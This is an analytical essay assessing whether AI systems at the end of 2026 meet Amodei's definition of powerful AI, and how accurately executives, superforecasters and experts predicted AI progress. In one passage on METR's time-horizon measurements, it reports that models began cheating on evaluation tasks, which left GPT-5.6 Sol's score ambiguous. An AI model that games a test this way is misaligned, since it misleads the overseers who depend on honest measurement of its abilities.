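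White-collar work shows early signs of trouble. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would have produced (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs.

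This is what we would see first if Amodei's warning were coming true. A company that can give routine work to AI will probably stop recruiting juniors before it dismisses anyone, so new graduates would suffer first. But the researchers name AI only as a possible cause, and the decline began in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and agents could do almost nothing useful. Interest rates had risen sharply by then, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. AI may have become the main cause since, but we can't tell from the totals whether or when it did.

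The totals also don't separate entry-level jobs from senior ones, so they can't measure progress towards "half". A better test would compare junior hiring in occupations where AI does much of the work, such as programming, with junior hiring in similar occupations where it does little. If Amodei is right, the gap should widen quickly in 2027 and 2028, even if the economy is growing.

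## Does AI at the end of 2026 meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI?

No publicly known AI system in early December 2026 has all six properties in Amodei's definition. The best models have solved problems that no human mathematician had been able to solve, and the largest companies can probably run millions of copies of them. But the models are much weaker at work that requires judgement, and they finish long tasks less dependably than a good employee would.

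### Expert work outside mathematics

Amodei's first property is being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The autumn's proofs establish this only for mathematics. Programming is probably the next clearest case. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, although security experts have been searching its code for more than 20 years.

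Legal work is further behind. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra passed legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on a test where work with a serious factual error gets no marks. At that ratio, Fable must have failed more than half of the assignments, although it leads a well-known index of general ability.

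AI has done less well at research that takes good ideas as well as skill. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, so the easy improvements had been made. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 cut it by about a further 1% and 1.5%. METR roughly estimates that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1%, so they would have achieved about 4% for $10,000. Newer models might do better.

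*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), tested judgement more directly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results count heavily against the first property, because scientists win Nobel Prizes partly for seeing which questions deserve years of work. Developers have trained models mostly on problems with checkable answers, but it may take years to find out whether a research question was a good choice.

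Biology is the field Amodei writes about most, and there is little evidence that AI meets his definition there. Nobody has credited an AI with a discovery on the scale of CRISPR. There is also no agreed test for an extremely good novel. OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra's prose as more direct, with "less filler", but that doesn't show it can write one.

### Using a computer better than anyone else

The second property requires a model to do everything a remote worker can do, better than the most capable people in the world. OpenAI reports that on a test that involves finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. The best human analysts would presumably be more consistent.

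Results like these depend partly on the setup, meaning the software that shows the model its task, passes on its actions and keeps its notes. One example is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in small, unfamiliar, game-like worlds without instructions, so the model has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and leading models scored below 1%.

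By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified both scores, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so the choice of setup affects Astra's ranking as well as its score.

Both scores are informative. It's reasonable to count a setup that engineers build once and then use for all kinds of work, since a new employee also gets suitable equipment. But if engineers have to build a new setup for each kind of work, they are supplying some of the adaptability that Amodei requires of the model. Even the perfect score shows only that Astra can solve these puzzles, not that it outperforms the best people at ordering materials, managing staff or editing a film.

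### Tasks that take days or weeks

For the third property, autonomy over long tasks, the best-known evidence is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. It estimates the times for the other tasks.
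3. It runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. It finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and again at 80%.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* collects the results. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
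|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

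The curve cuts the model's odds of success by the same factor each time a task doubles in length. For Mythos Preview, the odds are 4 to 1 at 3.1 hours and 1 to 1 at 17.4 hours, so each doubling cuts them by about 43%. If the curve holds outside this range, the model would succeed 20% of the time on tasks of about 98 hours, but 95% of the time only on tasks shorter than half an hour. METR cautions that it can't measure very high success rates accurately. Still, Amodei wants a model that works "in the way a smart employee would", and most employers expect an employee to succeed at more than half of their assignments.

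The intervals are wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of the 228 in its suite take people 16 hours or more, so it considers measurements above that length unreliable. METR researcher David Rein said of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The results also depend on the choice of tasks. METR originally gave Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, but later enlarged the suite and corrected its calculation.

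Models also began to cheat. In June METR couldn't settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

METR's November report added longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Extending the earlier trend from Opus 4.5's 4.9 hours gives about 34 hours by late November, which is close to a working week. If the week refers to 50% success, as METR's headline figures usually do, the 80% horizon is probably four to ten hours, because it has usually been four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon.

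Real work looks much harder for models than METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examined figures that Google and OpenAI published on their own staff's use of AI. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the equivalent was about 16 minutes after Naam adjusted for impossible or badly specified requests. Estimates based on METR's tasks were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

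Part of the gap exists because METR times people who are new to a task. Someone who knows the field may need only a tenth of the time, but even then a three- to fourfold gap remains. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that they involve no other people and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. METR's *Notes* reports its finding that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI code changes that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

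A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, so if performance on real work improved as fast as performance on METR's tasks, it would reach today's level on those tasks in about 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. If he is right, a model could have a time horizon of a month on METR's tasks and still need someone to check on it every hour in real work.

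### Laboratory equipment, copies and teamwork

The fourth property is the easiest to satisfy, because Amodei asks only that the model can control existing equipment through a computer and doesn't say how well. For this property, the model doesn't need to be able to run a biology laboratory for a month without help, for example. Many laboratory instruments already take instructions from software, so a model that writes code can operate them. The best public evidence of a model controlling equipment comes from Google DeepMind's factory trial with car parts.

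The fifth property, millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, depends mostly on chips. Companies don't publish how many copies of their best models they can run, but we can estimate it roughly. If a rack of AI chips draws 150 kilowatts, including cooling, one gigawatt would power about 6,700 racks, and each would have to serve 150 copies to reach a million. That is plausible because a rack normally handles many users' requests at once, though copies doing long tasks need more memory. Amodei expected the industry to build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, so the largest companies can probably run several million copies.

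Whether AI is fast enough to meet the definition is less certain. Models write much faster than people, but METR finds that they complete whole tasks only "several times faster". Models spend some of that time waiting for other software, which Amodei's definition allows.

OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem is the best evidence for the sixth property, cooperation between copies. The agents worked for about 880,000 hours in total, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person, and produced a single correct argument. Some of that effort may have been many agents trying separate ideas, which takes less coordination than building something together. Mathematics also gives a team an unusually clear goal, whereas the goals of a business project change and colleagues disagree about them. There is little evidence that thousands of agents could manage such a project.

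### Greenblatt's test of "early 2027"

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, avoided some of these arguments by asking what work powerful AI should be able to take over. In November 2025 he examined Anthropic's blog forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He inferred from Amodei's definition that such a system could do three things:

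- carry out virtually all AI research and development without people, at least about as fast as human researchers would
- do virtually all the remote scientific research and development at any one company, in most relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough chips to do them all at once.

He would consider the forecast clearly false if AI obviously couldn't do any of these by the start of July 2027. The first is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the companies. He assumed Anthropic meant about a 50% chance and put his own estimate at around 6%.

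To test Anthropic's prediction before 2027, Greenblatt worked out what should happen earlier if it was right. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and something like powerful AI arrives in September 2027. He judged that real progress in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. That left 27 months of scenario progress to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so he compressed the remaining schedule to about 60% of its length.

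| Date | What should happen if powerful AI arrives in March 2027 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers are 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day | Roughly met |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks | Missed on task length |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months | Missed on task length |
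| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | No sign of it by early December |
| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research and development | Not yet due |

These results rely on Greenblatt's guess that a model's time horizon on a company's own engineering tasks is half its METR figure. METR judged that the companies' internal models had reached 16 hours or more by mid-March 2026, which would mean eight hours or more, a working day, on the companies' own tasks. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work that month, although METR gave reasons to think such estimates are too high.

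The June milestone was much harder. A two-week task takes 80 working hours, so a model would have needed a METR horizon of about 160 hours. The best models had reached about 40 hours in November. At the current rate they will reach 160 hours around June 2027, a year late.

Greenblatt had expected this kind of miss, mainly because the schedule required progress much faster than the existing trend. He extrapolated that trend to time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of 2026. He also expected a long gap between impressive AI and full automation, because a model has to beat the best engineers, not just decent ones, and the last few skills it lacks may be the hardest to teach. Even after AI took over engineering, he thought it might need another one to four years to become powerful AI.

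He also didn't expect AI's help with research to close the gap quickly. Making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall AI progress by only about 70%. A breakthrough could change this, but he thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend came about once a decade. He took most seriously the counterargument that AI had barely been able to do this kind of programming 18 months earlier, so the trend was too short to trust. This made him less certain, and he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

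For that date he expected engineers to be about 1.75 times as fast and AI to typically complete tasks that take a person nearly a day, much like the March 2026 row in the table. He was too cautious, since Mythos Preview passed both of his year-end time horizons in April. A working week on METR's tasks converts to two and a half days of a company's own work, well beyond the one day he expected.

Naam's figures support the opposite conclusion. If the usual ratio applies to real work, nine to 16 minutes at 80% success would mean between half an hour and three hours at 50%. In that case, even Greenblatt's forecast was too optimistic, and his halving rule was badly wrong.

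Judged by benchmarks, progress was faster than Greenblatt expected but slower than Anthropic's forecast required. He had said in advance that in that case he would move his own dates earlier, and that Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic wrote in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that Claude was producing more than 90% of the company's code. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before they had coding agents. Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview increased output fourfold, and the company thought the real figure was a little lower.

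Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that the eightfold increase in code still implies that researchers more than doubled their output. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding and half on work like planning experiments. If coding took no time, they could at most double their planning, and if each experiment needed a fixed amount of code, they could use at most twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much, he concludes that they must have found other uses for it. Some of his colleagues disagree, and much of the extra code may have had little value.

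METR then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August to October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing staff. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace was 1.9 times as fast. Mowshowitz also reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

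METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the current speedup, and attributed about 80% of it to AI, with a lot of uncertainty (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). But researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, and that it did little of the research by itself. This may explain how Naam's figures and METR's can both be right. A company can move much faster by giving AI thousands of small tasks, even if its models often fail at large ones.

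The study has serious weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing this evidence could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the gain. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

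In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold gain for engineers speeds up progress by only 70%, so even if the staff were right, it wouldn't be surprising if the company's overall pace had only doubled.

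OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

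That striking change doesn't mean OpenAI's models are gaining capability seven times faster, because nobody knows how much research ability a given drop in loss provides. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, which suggests AI wasn't the main cause of the improvement in 2026.

Forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated still differ by years. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Jack Clark gives a chance of over 60% that an AI fully trains its own successor by the end of 2028. A simple model Kwa published in February 2026 predicted 99% automation in about 2032. Clark's figure leaves up to a 40% chance that no AI will have fully trained its successor almost two years after the date in Anthropic's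 blog post. If Greenblatt is right that powerful AI must be able to do this work, Clark's estimate is hard to reconcile with that post.

### The verdict on each property

| Property | Verdict in early December 2026 | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Met in mathematics and perhaps in programming, but not in most fields | Whether skill at checkable problems will carry over to judgement |
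| Interfaces | Not met | Whether results from specially adapted setups should count |
| Autonomy over long tasks | Partly met: week-long tasks, but only tidy ones and probably about half the time | Whether METR's tasks or the companies' own work is the better guide |
| Control of physical tools | Probably met, since the definition sets no standard of skill | How much a factory trial says about laboratories |
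| Millions of fast copies | Probably met for numbers, not yet for speed | Whether to measure speed by text produced or by tasks finished |
| Cooperation between copies | Met for some mathematics, unproven elsewhere | How much of the work was cooperation and how much was parallel search |

The overall answer doesn't depend on the strict wording about interfaces. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and models need supervision on ordinary engineering work. Both facts would count against AI meeting the definition even without the phrase about the most capable humans in the world.

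A stronger unreleased model could change the answer, but probably not one at Anthropic. METR's researchers had data on three internal models there, all stronger than any available to the public. By McCandlish's account, they still concluded that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

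## Did independent forecasters do better than the chief executives?

Most independent forecasters judged the speed of AI progress less accurately than the chief executives did. Superforecasters and academic researchers expected far too little progress, while people who follow AI closely did about as well as the executives. This comparison rests on shorter-term predictions that can already be checked, such as those about benchmark scores, company revenue and the solution of famous mathematical problems. We can't yet score anyone's date for powerful AI, because it hasn't arrived.

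### Superforecasters and surveyed experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made and debated forecasts (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those were about how well AI would do on particular tests, and the table shows the average chance each group gave to what happened.

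| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts gave these results two and a half times as much probability as the other group did. Four results are a small sample, and scores on the language tests tend to rise together. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

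The forecasters could also be too optimistic about technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. On average, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The institute says such programs did well partly because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly. Still, Amodei does roughly the same thing with the scaling laws, so his method deserves more respect than it usually gets from people who prefer careful judgement.

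The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), that asks AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) compared the early answers with company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those warnings.

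One of the panel's forecasts was nearly out of date before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median answers of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the increase that experts and superforecasters expected by the end of the year had appeared within three weeks.

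The panel also predicted when AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2037. The best models may have reached it already, since their 80% horizon in November 2026 was probably four to ten hours. Superforecasters were closer than experts this time, so they aren't always the group that predicts the slowest progress.

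### Mathematics surprised nearly everyone

The largest error was about mathematics. Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts on the LEAP panel, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey.

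| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Aidan McLau | 2024 | 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model solves a Millennium problem in 2025 |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 |
| Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians likely within a year |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 60% chance by 2040 that AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps |
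| OpenAI | November 2025 | Very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 |

The LEAP experts gave their event a 60% chance of happening by 2040, so the problem with their forecast is how soon the event happened. If the chance had been the same every year, it would have been only about 6% a year. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but he gave the event a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and unsolved problems.

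Schmidt's forecast was the most accurate, though Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy" at the time. McLau's forecast was about eight months too early, a much smaller error than the researchers' 28 years. OpenAI's forecast was too late, like the researchers', but by much less.

The researchers knew more about AI than almost anyone, so their miss suggests that expertise in a field doesn't guarantee skill in forecasting it. They may have judged the problems by how hard they were for people, which was a poor guide to how hard they would be for a machine that can make thousands of attempts and have each one checked.

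### People who follow AI closely

A different group of forecasters predicted 2025 much better. The newsletter AI Digest asked its readers to predict a set of AI results for the end of that year, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, describes most of them as fairly junior people with some experience in the field. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

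| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
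| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are good forecasts, considering that FrontierMath started at 2%, though some readers had seen better scores from OpenAI's o3 model before they answered. The readers were far off on cybersecurity and slightly too optimistic about software. They did worst outside the benchmarks, expecting about half the revenue the companies earned and roughly three times the actual level of public concern.

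Epoch AI also compared readers who expected human-level machines by 2030 with readers who expected them later, and found that the two groups were about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. An executive could therefore predict next year's test scores very well and still have no special insight into when AI will be able to do everything.

Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the economist Matthew Barnett as expecting the scenario *AI 2027* to look about right until around 2029, judged by "vibes". But he expects American economic growth to stay at or below 15% a year through 2029, and doesn't think labour force participation will halve. His forecasts and those in *AI 2027* could match on every benchmark until 2029 and still differ completely about what comes next.

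Panels became less accurate in 2026. Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025. In both cases he was more optimistic than most forecasters. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he wasn't sure it would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a reasonable hedge, but progress continued at the faster rate and then sped up again.

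Caution worked better for the economy, where, as Todd notes, most forecasters had rightly expected no large effect yet.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with enough numbers to check. It describes the course of events they thought most likely, but their median dates were later. This difference has confused many readers. One asked the group how it could expect a superhuman coder after AGI, and the group replied that its table gave the most likely year for AGI but the median for the coder. A forecaster who thinks 2028 is the single most likely year, but also gives substantial probability to much later years, can easily have a median in the 2030s.

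The AI Futures Project grades its scenario by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace. If the scenario has AI gaining 20 points on a test in a year and AI gains 10, the pace is 50%. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports an overall pace of about 65%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. Software scores were further behind, with a best result on SWE-Bench Verified of 74.5% against a predicted 85%.

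The overall grade depends a good deal on how the scores are averaged. The forecasters first averaged within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging all the predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%. The forecasters prefer the lower figures because nearly half of the predictions concerned computing power. That is a sensible reason, but any single percentage is still rough, especially since the forecasters graded their own work.

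*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the grade had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. It reports no sign that China's government had merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario had described as happening in mid-2026. Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts he checked, but it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

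To get dates, the authors rely partly on a simple calculation of when an "automated coder" will arrive. They define this as AI so good that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's version needs three guesses:

1. AI already makes the companies' engineers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it.
2. This gain doubles every five months.
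3. The automated coder arrives when engineers are 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If the gain doubles every 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after an adjustment, the date becomes November 2027. If AI currently makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR measured in an experiment, the date becomes May 2029. The date depends much less on today's speedup than on whether the doubling continues, and nobody has tracked this trend for long.

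The grade changed again in November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic. Using METR's figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which the scenario hadn't expected for another five months. Their own model had forecast slower progress than the scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the most aggressive in the group, it had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by then.

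Other measures are well behind the scenario. In its February grading, the AI Futures Project calculated that a typical path to the scenario's dates would have AI completing three-week tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Three working weeks is 120 hours, and the best models probably manage four to ten hours. At the current rate of doubling, they will need another 13 to 18 months to reach 120. Naam's figures from OpenAI's own work are also falling further behind the scenario. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated how much AI can do alone and underestimated how much it speeds up research, at least if METR's estimate is right.

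### Were the chief executives too optimistic?

Todd scored forecasts against what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had expected AI progress to be much slower than it was, AI experts had expected it to be somewhat slower, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Taylor, who posts as jessicata, came to nearly the opposite view of predictions in general, finding that most of those she reviewed about 2025 had overestimated AI.

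Taylor judged 12 predictions made between 2023 and 2025. She marked one correct, one partly correct and the other ten false or probably false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI progress. For example, one person predicted a score of 75% on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. The tenth, which Taylor made herself in 2023, underestimated progress. Marcus made the correct prediction, which was that no AI would pass more than four of a list of ten hard tasks by the end of the year.

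The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different periods. Taylor's stops at the end of 2025, a year in which AI progressed at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, while Todd's includes most of 2026, when progress sped up. For example, McLau forecast that a Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2025, and Taylor correctly marked this false. A reviewer in October 2026 would also have to mark it false, but would see that McLau had been far closer than nearly all the experts.

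They also covered different people. Taylor selects notable predictions about the near future, and she points out that people who make them are more likely to expect impressive AI. People who expect little to happen next year rarely post about it. LEAP surveys its whole panel, so its medians include people who would never have volunteered a bold claim.

The comparison also depends on the kind of claim. Many of the predictions Taylor judged were about thresholds, such as AGI or the replacement of half of white-collar jobs. AI can improve faster than most people expect and still reach a threshold years after the predicted date. Most of the forecasts that panels got badly wrong were about test scores and revenue, where even slightly faster progress raises the figure.

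Taylor's review provides little evidence about chief executives in particular, because only two of the 12 predictions came from people who run leading AI companies. One was Amodei's claim about 90% of code. The other was Elon Musk's 2024 forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which Taylor called mostly false.

Todd's verdict that the leaders were "slightly too optimistic" also needs care, because it depends on whose claims we count. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence might arrive that year and would arrive the next year "for sure", a prediction that now has less than a month left. Including many claims like that would make the leaders look reckless, while OpenAI's forecast of very small discoveries in 2026 would make them look too cautious.

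His rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise takes one to three times as long as they say. Applying this to Amodei's January 2026 estimate of one to two years would put powerful AI between January 2027 and January 2032. But a rule that works for promises about the next few months may fail for longer-term ones, because the last steps to powerful AI could be unusually hard, or AI could speed up the research that leads to it.

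### Did they answer the same questions?

Forecasters on a panel give a number for a precise question by a fixed date. Executives choose what to predict, when to predict it and how strongly to word it, so they can avoid questions they aren't sure about. Neither Altman nor Amodei said in an essay what AI would score on FrontierMath or how long a task it would complete by December 2026, so we can't know whether they would have beaten Todd's 32%.

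Revenue is the closest thing to a question that both the independent forecasters and the chief executives answered. According to Todd, superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion by July. Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026. Growing at a steady rate, it would have been earning about $46 billion a year at the start of September, but its revenue that month was running at about $65 billion a year. The plan was too low, but it was closer than the $38 billion in *AI 2027*. The comparison isn't very fair, because Anthropic could see its own sales.

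Good guesses about speed also provide only limited support for a date, because nobody knows where on the scaling curve powerful AI lies. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views about the long-term risk to humanity. The questions were about risk, and most had little to do with AI timelines, so the result doesn't apply exactly here. It should still make us doubt that we can use a good record for 2025 and 2026 to decide whom to believe about 2035.

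### When outsiders expect AGI

Independent forecasters disagree with one another about AGI much more than the executives do.

| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
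| Metaculus users | September 2026 | AGI | Median February 2033 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | A country of geniuses | Even odds by February 2028 to February 2029 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

LEAP's experts expect AGI even later than their median date of 2050 suggests, because that date assumes AGI arrives this century. The median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Combining the two medians gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and an even chance by around 2057, though these figures are rough because the medians come from separate questions.

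LEAP's definition is also stricter than Amodei's in some ways. The AI must be on sale to the public, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every such occupation. Amodei requires higher ability, comparable to a Nobel Prize winner's, but only in most relevant fields and with no limit on price. An expert could therefore expect powerful AI in 2035 and LEAP's version in 2045 without contradiction. The difference in definitions may explain some of the gap between the forecasts, but it is unlikely to explain 20 years.

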